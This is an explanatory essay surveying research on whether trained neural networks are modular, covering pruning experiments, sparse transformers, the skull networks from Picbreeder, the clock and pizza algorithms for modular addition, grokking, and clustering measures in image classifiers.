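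The six-node networks from the discussion of wiring show why a penalty of this kind can determine whether a network becomes modular. Both networks pass each input unchanged to its own output, but one mixes the inputs across eight connections with weights of magnitude 1/√2, while the other has two separate chains, here with weights of 1.

| | Mixed network | Separate chains |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the task | 0 | 0 |
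| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 5.66 | 4 |
| Number of connections | 8 | 4 |

An objective that measures only error cannot distinguish the two networks. Nor can the common penalty on squared weights, which many developers add to the objective. A penalty on absolute weights or on the number of connections favours the separate chains. (The example is simpler than a real network because its hidden units are linear. With ReLU units, one usually can't mix the signals so freely without changing the output.)

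Clune and colleagues then changed the goal once, from "both" to "either". The networks that had evolved under the connection penalty adapted faster. This suggests that modules first appear because connections are penalized and become useful later, when the environment changes, which is a different order of events from Kashtan and Alon's. It would also mean that modules can make a system adaptable without having evolved for that reason.

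The penalty isn't defined in terms of modules, which makes the result more interesting than if the experimenters had rewarded modularity directly, as some researchers do by adding a term for clustered weights to the training objective. But it is still an added pressure, and its effect depends on the structure of the task. If every output depended on every input in a complicated way, the network that did the task with the smallest penalty might not have separate parts.

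### Pruning a network that already works

These simulations used evolution and very small networks, so they don't show whether gradient descent would separate the parts by itself. Patil and colleagues tested this on a task with four binary inputs and four binary outputs. The first two outputs depend only on the first two inputs, and the last two outputs only on the last two inputs. They trained nine networks, with one, two or three hidden layers of 24, 36 or 48 units, until each gave the correct outputs for every input combination.

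To see whether the wiring had separated, they took every path from input *i* to output *j*, multiplied the absolute weights along the path, and added up the results:

$$\pi(i,j) = \sum_{\text{paths } i\to j}\ \prod_{\text{weights } w \text{ on the path}} |w|$$

If a network keeps the two halves of the task apart, this number should be much smaller when the input and output come from different halves than when they come from the same half. It was significantly smaller in the networks with one hidden layer, but Patil and colleagues found no significant difference in the six deeper networks.

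Each of their tests compares four values with four others, so it could miss a modest difference. The measure also doesn't account for cancellation. In the mixed six-node network, π is 1 for every pair of input and output, but the first input has no effect on the second output because it contributes +½ along one path and −½ along the other. Something similar must happen in the deeper networks, since their final answers are all correct and so cannot depend on the irrelevant inputs. The experiment therefore shows that the wiring was not clearly separated, but the two halves might still have used separate subspaces, which Patil and colleagues did not test.

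Networks without clearly separate wiring can do this task perfectly. By the odds test, perfect performance is therefore little evidence of structural modularity, even on a task that divides completely into separate subtasks.

A second task tested whether a network would compute an intermediate result once and reuse it. The task had four inputs and 16 outputs, and every output depended on the same few intermediate results. A network with hidden layers of three and two units could learn it. When Patil and colleagues trained wider networks, nearly all the hidden units were needed to account for 90% of the path strength, however wide the layers were. Gradient descent therefore spread the computation across most of the available units, even though a compact solution existed.

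They then recovered the missing structure by pruning, that is, removing parts of the network and retraining what remained:

1. Train the full network.
2. Estimate how much the error would change if each hidden unit's activation were set to zero, and remove a percentage of the units with the smallest effect.
3. Retrain, and repeat until the network can no longer match its original accuracy. Then go back to the last successful version and remove fewer units at a time, until it isn't possible to remove even one.
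4. Do the same for individual connections, starting with the smallest weights.

Pruning only the connections separated unrelated inputs and outputs, but it didn't reduce the first hidden layer to the three reused units. Patil and colleagues suspect that early rounds of pruning remove some connections from every unit, leaving none with enough to compute a result that depends on all the inputs. Removing whole units first avoids this.

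To find modules in the pruned network, they group the units in each layer that feed into similar later units, then merge groups in neighbouring layers that share most of their connections. Unlike the masks of Csordás and colleagues, this method doesn't require knowing the subtasks in advance.

The method also worked on larger networks. In one experiment, the network received two images of handwritten digits side by side and had to name both. Patil and colleagues ran 36 trials with different widths, depths and random starts, and required the pruned networks to keep an accuracy of 99%. In 33 trials, removing units and connections under this requirement produced two completely separate modules. The networks had been at least this accurate before pruning, so the modules weren't necessary for the accuracy.

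Reading two unrelated digits is an especially easy case because it amounts to two tasks. Another task combined the digits through three logical functions. Pruning usually recovered separate parts for the three outputs, but it separated the digit-reading parts only when the network was deeper, and the middle layers rarely divided cleanly. The method became less reliable on the logical tasks when two sub-functions shared more of their inputs. This is a serious limitation for language, where the same few words may matter for grammar, meaning and arithmetic at once.

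The modules also depended on the network's depth. One logical function has a natural description with five levels, in which two separate sub-functions feed an intermediate one that two further functions use. Networks with enough layers recovered all three kinds of part. Shallower networks recovered only the two separate sub-functions and merged the rest, which is also valid because the same function can be written with fewer levels. So even a fully specified task may have no single set of parts that a good network should contain.

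A pruned network is a new network. Pruning and retraining can reveal how a task could be divided, which is mainly what Patil and colleagues set out to discover, but it doesn't show that the original network divided the task that way. Their first experiments suggest that it often didn't.

### How separate the wiring has to be

Designers can also impose separate wiring from the start and test whether the parts take on separate jobs. In Béna and Goodman (2021), *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, two sub-networks, each with 100 neurons, receive images of different digits. Every neuron connects to every other neuron in its own sub-network. The experimenters vary the fraction of possible connections between the sub-networks, *p*, from a single connection in each direction to all 10,000.

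The network has to return one of the digits if the two have the same parity (both odd or both even), and the other digit if they don't. Each sub-network therefore needs only one bit of information about the other's digit, its parity. A sensible engineer would have each sub-network recognise its own digit and send that digit's parity to the other.

For this design, Newman's score has a simple form:

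$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

It cannot exceed 0.5, because there are only two groups of equal size. A few values show how quickly it approaches this limit:

| Connections in each direction | *p* | *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,765 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 1,100 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.4999 |

Specialisation is hard to define here because neither sub-network ever had to name a digit on its own, so Béna and Goodman used three measures. In the first, they passed each sub-network's output through a bottleneck of five neurons, froze the rest, and retrained the last layer to name either digit. In the second, they trained a mask to keep the 5% of weights most useful for naming a digit, and counted how many were in each sub-network. In the third, they held one digit fixed, changed the other, and checked how similar a sub-network's activity remained.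 A specialised sub-network should do well with its own digit and badly with the other, and its activity should hardly change when only the other digit changes.

All three measures of specialisation rose as the connections between the sub-networks became sparser, but mostly when the connections were sparsest. The bottleneck and similarity measures began to rise only when *Q* exceeded 0.49 (fewer than about 100 connections in each direction). The mask measure rose slightly from the start, but not substantially until *Q* was about 0.4. At a *Q* of 0.35, a network could show little or no specialisation.

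The likely reason is that even 100 connections can carry far more than one bit. Each connection transmits a graded value, and the sub-networks exchange signals over several time steps, so much information about each digit can pass between them. The task does not penalise a sub-network for using that information.

The first measure detects whether information about a digit reaches the bottleneck, but not whether the network needs it there. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that none of the measures is entirely satisfactory alone, but they are somewhat reassured that the measures broadly agree. The exact thresholds probably depend on the task and on the size of the sub-networks. Still, the experiment clearly shows that visible clusters in a network's wiring need not do separate jobs. It also means that a mild pressure towards clustered wiring may not be enough to produce functional modules.

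### Sparse training in language models

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of a set of simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close quoted text in computer code, they pruned the model to isolate the part responsible. The resulting circuits were often small enough for a person to follow from one neuron to the next, and many of their neurons corresponded to recognisable concepts.

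For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser made its circuits easier to understand but reduced its capability. Larger models offered a better compromise between the two. However, Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than in the models that companies deploy.

Here the limit on weights created the pressure, as pruning did in the experiments of Patil and colleagues. Ordinary language models also learn to close quotation marks, without any such limit. A sparse network may still not be modular, since a few connections may be enough to make one job depend on another. A small circuit for quotation marks could share neurons with circuits for many other jobs.

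The loss of capability also affects what we can infer from success. Suppose transformers trained with sparse weights tend to score lower than dense ones of the same size. Learning that one of these models scored very well should then make us *less* confident that its weights are sparse. The last row of the earlier table of odds shows this case, where success is evidence against the structure that an interpreter would like to find.

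## Networks that behave alike and differ inside

The six-node networks with mixed and separate wiring gave the same outputs for every input. One can prove with matrix algebra that any linear network with a hidden layer has many such equivalents, and researchers have found similar cases in experiments on trained nonlinear networks.

### Scrambling a network without changing its output

Take a network with one hidden layer and no activation functions. Its first layer multiplies the input by a matrix $W_1$, and its second multiplies the result by $W_2$. If *M* is any invertible matrix, meaning that another matrix $M^{-1}$ undoes its effect, then

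$$W_2W_1 = (W_2M^{-1})(MW_1)$$

A network with the weights $MW_1$ and $W_2M^{-1}$ therefore gives the same output as the original for every input. Suppose that the original consists of two separate chains, one that doubles $x_1$ and one that triples $x_2$. One scrambled version is

$$h_1 = 2x_1 + x_2 \qquad h_2 = x_1 + x_2$$
$$y_1 = 2h_1 - 2h_2 \qquad y_2 = -3h_1 + 6h_2$$

Now every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. For the inputs 1 and 1, the hidden activations are 3 and 2 and the outputs are 2 and 3, as in the original. But silencing $h_1$ changes the outputs to −4 and 12, and silencing $h_2$ changes them to 6 and −9, so each hidden unit contributes to both jobs.

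Networks with separate blocks are rare among equivalent networks. Suppose a network has 100 hidden units in two separate blocks of 50. The matrix *M* then has 10,000 entries, and it keeps the blocks separate only if 5,000 particular entries are zero (ignoring changes in the order of the units). A random *M* would almost certainly mix the blocks. Training by gradient descent isn't random sampling, so this isn't an estimate of how many trained networks are mixed.

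Scrambling does preserve separable subspaces. In the example, the hidden activity is $x_1(2,1) + x_2(1,1)$, so each input still has its own direction, and applying $M^{-1}$ separates them again. If *M* is a rotation, perpendicular directions stay perpendicular. The scrambled network is therefore still modular in the weaker, linear sense that Saha and colleagues define, even though we can't tell from its behaviour whether its wiring has clusters.

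Activation functions limit this freedom. If the hidden layer applies a function σ, the scrambling works in general only when σ(*Mz*) = *M*σ(*z*). For ReLU, *M* can reorder the units or rescale each by a positive number, but it cannot mix them. For example, suppose *M* takes the sum and difference of two units whose inputs are 1 and −1. Applying ReLU and then *M* gives 1 and 1, while applying *M* and then ReLU gives 0 and 2.

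Nonlinear networks still have some freedom to differ inside while producing the same outputs. A pair of ReLU units can transmit any number unchanged, because *z* = ReLU(*z*) − ReLU(−*z*), so a network with spare units can carry scrambled signals. The residual stream of a transformer has no activation function of its own, so one can rotate it and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it without changing the outputs, as long as the rescaling steps depend only on the stream's overall length. Nonlinear networks can also reach the same outputs by entirely different methods.

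Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, describes a general problem for systems that learn by prediction. Different internal mechanisms can produce identical observable behavior, even when an experimenter intervenes on the observable variables. Thomas attributes disordered representations in trained networks to "gauge ambiguity", a term from physics for differences in description that no measurement can detect. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. If the disorder came only from the choice of coordinates, changing them should remove it, but in at least one well-studied case the obvious changes did not.

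### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that generate the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre of the picture, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running a network on every pixel generates the whole picture, so the picture shows the network's behaviour on the whole input grid. Recording a hidden unit's activation at every pixel gives an image of what that unit computes.

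The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Visitors chose parents from a set of 15 images, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT mutated and recombined the networks that generated the chosen images. NEAT starts with small networks and occasionally adds units and connections. Visitors had no fixed target and chose images that interested them. Among the skull's ancestors, left–right symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, long before any of them looked like a skull.

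Kumar and colleagues trained the second network by gradient descent to copy the finished skull. They wanted both networks to have the same architecture, but the evolved one was an irregular graph with connections that skipped layers. When they gave that graph random weights and trained it, it got stuck in all three attempts. They therefore converted the evolved network into an ordinary layered one:

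1. Sort the units into layers according to the order in which the network computes them.
2. Wherever a connection skips layers, add units that pass its value along unchanged.
3. Keep each unit's original activation function (some are sine waves or bell curves) and copy over the weights.

The converted network performs exactly the same computation as the evolved one. Kumar and colleagues then gave the layered architecture new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps on all 65,536 pixels. The resulting picture looks identical to the original.

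The hidden units of the two networks produce very different images. In the evolved network, symmetrical patterns appear early and persist through the layers. It has only 24 distinct patterns, some of which correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose or mouth. The trained network's patterns are irregular and finely detailed, and the two sides of the skull do not become symmetrical until the output layer.

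The networks also respond differently when someone gradually changes a single weight. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, such changes distort the picture and nearly always break its symmetry. Networks that draw a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem from side to side, whereas in the trained one a weight that alters the apple's size also alters its stem. Kumar and colleagues chose which of these weight changes to illustrate, but they published all of them.

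The trained network might look disordered only because individual units are the wrong coordinates for viewing it. To check this, Kumar and colleagues re-expressed each layer using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The patterns became slightly more orderly but remained far less so than those of the evolved network. The researchers also changed the weights along random directions, and again only the evolved network produced meaningful variations.

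This is good evidence that the trained network has no shared mechanism for symmetry. It is weaker evidence against separable subspaces, because a random direction will usually cut across several subspaces even in a perfectly modular network. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that principal component analysis is only one of many possible changes of coordinates. They also trained networks with only ReLU units and found them similarly disordered, so the unusual activation functions don't explain the result.

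### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because disconnected mechanisms do what one could, such as drawing both sides of a symmetrical face. It is entangled because mechanisms for independent features interfere with each other. In Csordás and colleagues' terms, fracture is a lack of reuse and entanglement is a lack of specialisation. The opposite, a unified factored representation, would resemble a modular decomposition of the behaviour.

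Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured entangled representations, possibly in large language models too. They don't claim that gradient descent always does this. They cite a 2011 experiment that used NEAT to evolve networks towards Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the ones that originally produced the images, so the fixed target may matter more than the algorithm.

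The skull networks refute the claim that success entails an orderly internal structure, since two networks with the same architecture and practically the same outputs differ so much inside. They are much weaker evidence of how often training produces disorder. Kumar and colleagues analysed only three pictures in depth, using small networks. The training set also contained every pixel of the picture, so there were no unseen pixels for the trained network to predict by using symmetry.

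The comparison is also unusual because Picbreeder's visitors kept choosing networks whose offspring they liked, which favours networks that vary in sensible ways. Each target was also a picture that an orderly network had already produced, and an arbitrary picture might have no such network. *Compositionality*, the building of a whole from reusable parts, is a related property. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds it in the Picbreeder setting, but only within a narrow range of depth and connectivity. Disorder is therefore common in these experiments but not inevitable.

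### What retraining reveals

Further training can reveal internal differences between networks that behave alike. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied networks that compute the absolute value |*x*|. They built one by hand from two ReLU units, using |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), and trained others of the same overall size from data. They then retrained each network on non-negative inputs only, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 and raising it again, for 20 rounds. They measured forgetting by each network's errors on negative inputs.

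The hand-built network forgot much less, as long as the slope changed in small enough steps. It had no advantage when the new target was a sawtooth wave, which doesn't share the symmetry. The evolved Picbreeder networks also forgot less than trained ones when Lehman and Stanley retrained them on part of a picture, such as the skull's mouth. When the new target had an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, both kinds forgot a great deal.

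The two skull networks therefore differ in an important way, even though their pictures don't show it. The hand-built network has an advantage because both sides of the function feed into a shared mechanism, so a change learned on one side carries over to the other. But this advantage comes from reuse, and separate modules for the two sides would not provide it.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to obtain orderly representations from gradient descent itself. Their method adds a second network, which they call a unified factored organizer. It compresses the main network's activations through a narrow bottleneck and tries to reconstruct them. The main network then minimises

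$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the reconstruction error and λ sets its importance. The method standardises the activations first, so the main network can't reduce this error just by making them smaller. The organizer trains only on the activations it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it might learn to accommodate the irregular ones, and the pressure on the main network to tidy them up would disappear.

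In successful runs, networks trained this way drew the Picbreeder butterfly with more regular and symmetrical hidden patterns than ordinary training produced. The results varied with the random start, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. So gradient descent can find more orderly solutions if the objective rewards them, much as penalizing connections can produce separate wiring. However, the organizer rewards activations that are easy to compress, which need not form modules. One version produced many redundant copies of the same regular patterns.

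### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is a more ordinary task than drawing a single picture, and every problem has a definite answer. It works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add on a clock with 59 hours instead of 12, and found that networks with perfect scores used different algorithms.

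Many of the networks placed the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. In the *clock* algorithm, the network adds the two angles and gets 390 degrees, which is the same as 30, or one o'clock. In the *pizza* algorithm, it finds the midpoint between the two positions and doubles the angle of that point as seen from the centre. The midpoint between 10 and 3 is at 15 degrees, which doubles to 30.

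| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Added angles | Midpoint's distance from the centre | Midpoint's angle, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 11 = 9 | 270° | 0.97 | 270° |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 30° | 0.26 | 30° |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 240° | 0 | undefined |

The pizza algorithm fails in the last row because 1 and 7 are opposite each other. Their midpoint is the centre, as is that of 2 and 8, even though the two sums have different answers. This weakness helps researchers to tell the algorithms apart. For a candidate answer *c*, the scores are

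$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$
$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

where *w* is the angle between consecutive numbers. Only the pizza score depends on *a* − *b*, the gap between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in one network and found that the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

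With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite on a circle, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. The network reduced these errors by using several circles with different spacings. It answered 32.8% of the sums correctly with one circle, 91.4% with three and all of them with six.

Architecture largely determined which algorithm appeared. The clock algorithm needs multiplication, which attention can provide, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute. When Zhong and colleagues gradually replaced ordinary attention with constant weights, the networks switched from the clock algorithm to the pizza algorithm but still got every held-out sum right. Wider networks were also more likely to use the pizza algorithm. Many networks used neither, as only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles.

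*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues verified that the MLP doubles the angle, one step of the pizza algorithm, by trying every input, but didn't explain how the MLP does this. Their description of the algorithm is therefore incomplete, though the two algorithms' different scores don't depend on that explanation.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents a stronger challenge by arguing that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 11 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Similarly, each cluster of neurons in these networks favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and together the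 clusters single out the right one.

Success may therefore reveal more about the general form of a network's algorithm than about its details. But the shared algorithm's clusters all work on the same step, identifying the answer, so each step of the task doesn't have its own module. Losing one cluster should make many sums less reliable without removing a distinct ability.

### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

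Kumar and colleagues cite two studies that found language models do arithmetic in a messier way than the schoolbook method, which would suggest separate parts for adding digits and carrying. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported that language models use a collection of heuristics, such as rules that apply only within a certain range of numbers. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by a rule that roughly 40 plus roughly 50 is about 92. That rule alone can't give the exact answer, but a rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5 would narrow it to 95.

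Similarly, a transformer trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello learned to track the state of the board. Later analysis found that it did so with many local rules, whereas a programmer would write one rule for capturing pieces and apply it everywhere. One of the local rules updated three particular squares if the last move was on a particular square and two of its neighbours were occupied.

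These heuristics may be modules in a limited sense, if removing one affects only the cases it covers. But the original inference predicts parts that each carry out a step of the arithmetic, whereas these heuristics handle overlapping groups of problems. A model can get the same sums right with either structure.

Kumar and colleagues also infer separate mechanisms from uneven behaviour. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as nine things in all three trials, but answered ten in all three for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They call this clear evidence that it used different algorithms for different objects. That seems too strong, because a single shared adder would also fail if an earlier step passed it the wrong numbers for animals. They report that GPT-4 answers correctly for every kind of object, but acknowledge that this doesn't settle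 whether its counting is unified or just covers more cases.

### What success on new inputs rules out

The best reply to these examples is that they rely on too low a standard for success. A network can succeed on its training examples by memorising them, but a lookup table gives no output for an input it hasn't stored. Success on new inputs should therefore be better evidence about a network's internal structure.

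Accuracy on new problems is better evidence, as Sheppard and colleagues' other experiment illustrates. They trained transformers on half of the 9,312 division problems modulo 97. In a typical run, a network solved the training half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps and reached 99% only after about 79,000. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. Training accuracy was nearly perfect both before and after it, but the activations had become much more regular, and only accuracy on the new problems reflected that change.

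A lookup table of the training half would have to guess the other answers and would get about 1% of them right, so a score of 99% on them rules out such a table. This test works so well because similar-looking division problems have unrelated answers. On many other tasks, a network could copy the answer from the most similar stored example. A photograph classifier that did this might do well on new photographs without learning any general rule.

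A network that relies on narrow rules can also pass many tests on new inputs. A rule for adding numbers between 30 and 50, for example, works on pairs in that range that never appeared in training. To expose such rules, a tester has to change the conditions they depend on. One way is to change the number base. 36 + 58 is 94 in ordinary notation but 105 in base 9, where each column carries at nine. Kumar and colleagues cite studies in which language models did worse in base 9, and in which some did worse on school mathematics problems when only the numbers changed. Newer models may do better on both, but they could have improved by learning a larger set of narrow rules.

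Generalisation rules out pure memorisation and sometimes narrow rules, but it doesn't show which of the methods that generalise a network uses. The clock and pizza networks both solved every held-out problem, as did many networks that used neither of these circular algorithms.

Sheppard and colleagues regard grokking as strong evidence of good representations, and their organizer made it happen sooner. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the median time to grok fell from 98,000 steps to 8,000 in the best version. This supports a connection between regular activations and generalisation, but it doesn't show that regular activations belong to separate modules. Networks without an organizer also grokked eventually. In some versions, even an organizer with fixed random weights made grokking more than twice as fast, so part of the benefit may come simply from limiting how much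 the activations can vary.

Generalising outside the training range is a harder test, but it too depends on more than the network's organisation. According to Lehman and Stanley, ordinary trained networks usually fail to extend |*x*| beyond the interval they trained on, whereas the hand-built network works everywhere. But a repeating triangle wave also fits the training points between −1 and 1, and at *x* = 2 it equals 0, while |*x*| equals 2. A network that had learned the triangle wave would fail the test even if its internal structure were as orderly as the hand-built network's.

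At most, these tests favour compact solutions, which use a few general rules in place of many stored cases. Compact solutions sometimes have modules, since a network that needs the same operation in many places can save weights by computing it once. Compactness can also work against separate parts, as in the three-job network, where the version with a single shared unit was more compact than the version with three copies. Kumar and colleagues argue similarly that the shortest possible description of the skull picture might not have separate controls for the eyes and jaw, because nothing in a single picture requires them to move independently.

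Task success best supports inferring modules when the network succeeds on new combinations. Suppose a network must report the colour and shape of objects that come in ten colours and ten shapes, and it trains on only half of the 100 combinations. If it also gets the other 50 right, it probably processes colour in much the same way whatever the shape. A memorised list of combinations would fail on those 50, and so would most methods that relied on particular shapes to identify each colour.

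Even this is better evidence for separable subspaces than for separate wiring. If the network has a purely linear stage, the scrambling described earlier can mix colour and shape across all of that stage's units without changing the network's answer for any combination, familiar or new.

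## Tests of modularity in trained networks

Because a network's outputs are weak evidence of its structure, researchers have looked for modules inside trained networks directly. Some measure how strongly the weights cluster. Others remove weights, neurons or subspaces and record which tasks the network then performs worse. Several studies also compare networks that do the same task equally well.

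### Clusters in pruned image classifiers

In an early study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, the researchers trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 units on three collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). They then pruned each network until 90% of its weights were zero, divided it into four groups, and compared its normalised cut with those of 320 shuffled copies. Shuffling keeps the number of zeros and the sizes of the weights, so a lower cut in the original must come from how training and pruning arranged them. (A later paper, *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, has superseded this one.)

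For each collection, ten networks were trained in the ordinary way and ten with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training so that the network can't rely on a few units.

| Images | Dropout | Test accuracy | Average cut | Average cut of shuffled copies | Networks with a lower cut than all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 98.4% | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
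| MNIST | Yes | 97.9% | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 89.3% | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 86.9% | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 41.5% | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 42.2% | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

Dividing a cut by four gives roughly the share of a group's connection strength that leads out of the group. That share is 43% for the most clustered networks in the table, compared with about 60% for untrained networks. So the trained networks are clustered, but only weakly, and the researchers describe them as still rather monolithic in absolute terms.

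The study found, unexpectedly, that dropout made clusters stronger. A unit that may lose any of its inputs should spread its weight over many of them, which ought to make clusters weaker. The study did not settle the cause.

The CIFAR-10 networks directly test whether success supports inferring modularity. Networks trained with and without dropout were almost equally accurate, but nine of the ten with dropout were significantly clustered, compared with one of the ten without. Five of the networks without dropout were less clustered than every one of their own shuffles. Half of the 20 networks were clustered overall, and learning that one of them scored about 42% still leaves an even chance that it is clustered. Knowing whether it was trained with dropout would be far more informative.

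Learning does seem to matter, though, because pruned networks that succeed at a task tend to be more clustered than those that fail at it. Networks trained on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels could not learn the labels, and after pruning none was more clustered than its shuffled versions. Networks trained on only 3,000 such images, without dropout, memorised every label. Before pruning, they were no more clustered than untrained networks, but after pruning all ten were significantly clustered.

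Networks trained on random labels were about as clustered as networks trained to recognise clothing, even though random labels have no subtasks for separate parts to specialise in. Clustering therefore isn't evidence that a network has divided its task into meaningful steps.

The researchers also tested whether clusters matter to performance. They divided one Fashion-MNIST network into ten clusters, silenced the neurons of one cluster in one layer at a time, and compared the loss of accuracy with that from silencing 100 random sets of the same size. Some of these groups clearly mattered more than the random sets, but many did not. Because the test measured only overall accuracy, it could not show whether an important group had a specific function or contributed to everything the network did. The researchers stress that they learned almost nothing about what each cluster does.

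### Clusters added by training

Pruning probably accounts for much of this structure. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, looked for clusters in networks that nobody had pruned. Their measure is the share of a layer's squared weights that lie inside clusters:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

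With *k* equal clusters chosen at random, *C* is about 1/*k*. *C* uses squared weights, so strong connections have more influence. In the six-node network with chains of strength 4 and cross-connections of strength 1, *C* is 32/34, or 0.94, for each layer. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the best two-cluster division their algorithm found had a *C* of only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. They report similar results for Pythia-70m, a small language model, and call such networks highly enmeshed.

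They then tried to train the clusters in. They divided the neurons of a layer into four equal blocks, chosen arbitrarily, and changed the objective to

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda C$$

so that gradient descent weakens the connections between blocks. On modular addition, a one-layer transformer still solved the task completely when every component had split into fully separate clusters. Perfect performance is therefore compatible with complete clustering of this kind, just as it is compatible with its absence.

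Golechha and colleagues tested whether the clusters in the CIFAR-10 network had specialised. They ran the network with only one cluster switched on, to test whether that cluster was sufficient for recognising a class, and then with only that cluster switched off, to test whether it was necessary. One cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. However, the clusters of an ordinary network also specialised in particular classes, and in the third version of the paper they conclude that training for clusters produced no additional specialisation.

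Training with an extra term in the objective produced smaller circuits. For each class, the researchers removed connections that didn't contribute to recognising it and counted the remaining parameters. Circuits in the network trained without the extra term had 61% more parameters on average. The term penalises only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 weights, less than 0.4%, so deleting those weights can't explain the difference, and training must have rearranged the computation more widely.

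The separated blocks likely failed to specialise partly because the penalty applies to single weight matrices. Two blocks that are separate in one layer can mix in the next, and in a transformer every block writes to the same residual stream, which all later layers can read. Golechha and colleagues suggest that their clusters may also be at the wrong level of detail, and that specialisation might appear at a finer or coarser one.

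### Specialisation without reuse

Csordás and colleagues start from a function instead of a cluster, and use weight masks to find the weights that perform it. Their results on specialisation support modularity, but their results on reuse count against it.

To test for specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers and give only the last two digits of the answer. An extra input told the network which operation to perform. They compared a feedforward network, in which signals pass once through the layers, with an LSTM, a recurrent network that can store information between steps. In both, addition and multiplication shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, where most of the calculation presumably happens. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

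Before masking, the feedforward network and the LSTM were both nearly perfect at addition and multiplication, but they had separated the two operations to different degrees. When the experimenters kept only the addition weights and gave the networks multiplication problems, the feedforward network tended to output the sum, as expected if a separate multiplier had been removed. The LSTM tended to output invalid answers, which suggests that its two operations were more intertwined.

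Image classifiers also showed specialisation, although one might expect all classes to share the same detectors for edges and textures. Csordás and colleagues trained masks on CIFAR-10 with one class left out, so that the masks would remove weights useful only for that class. Accuracy dropped sharply on the missing class but hardly at all on the others. With the aeroplane weights removed, the network often mistook aeroplanes for birds or ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds.

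To test for reuse, the experimenters gave the network two pairs of numbers through separate inputs, and it had to add each pair. A sensible designer would build one adder and use it twice. The next table shows accuracy when the experimenters kept either the weights needed for the first sum or all the other weights. Guessing would be right about 1% of the time.

| Network | Weights kept | First sum | Second sum |
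|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those needed for the first sum | 100% | 1% |
| Feedforward | All others | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM | Those needed for the first sum | 100% | 1% |
| LSTM | All others | 2% | 100% |

The networks learned addition twice, once for each pair of numbers. A feedforward network can't put two pairs through one adder at the same time, so the experimenters presented one pair at a time when they trained and tested its masks. The LSTM could have processed the pairs one after the other, and in one version of the experiment it had to, but it still learned two adders.

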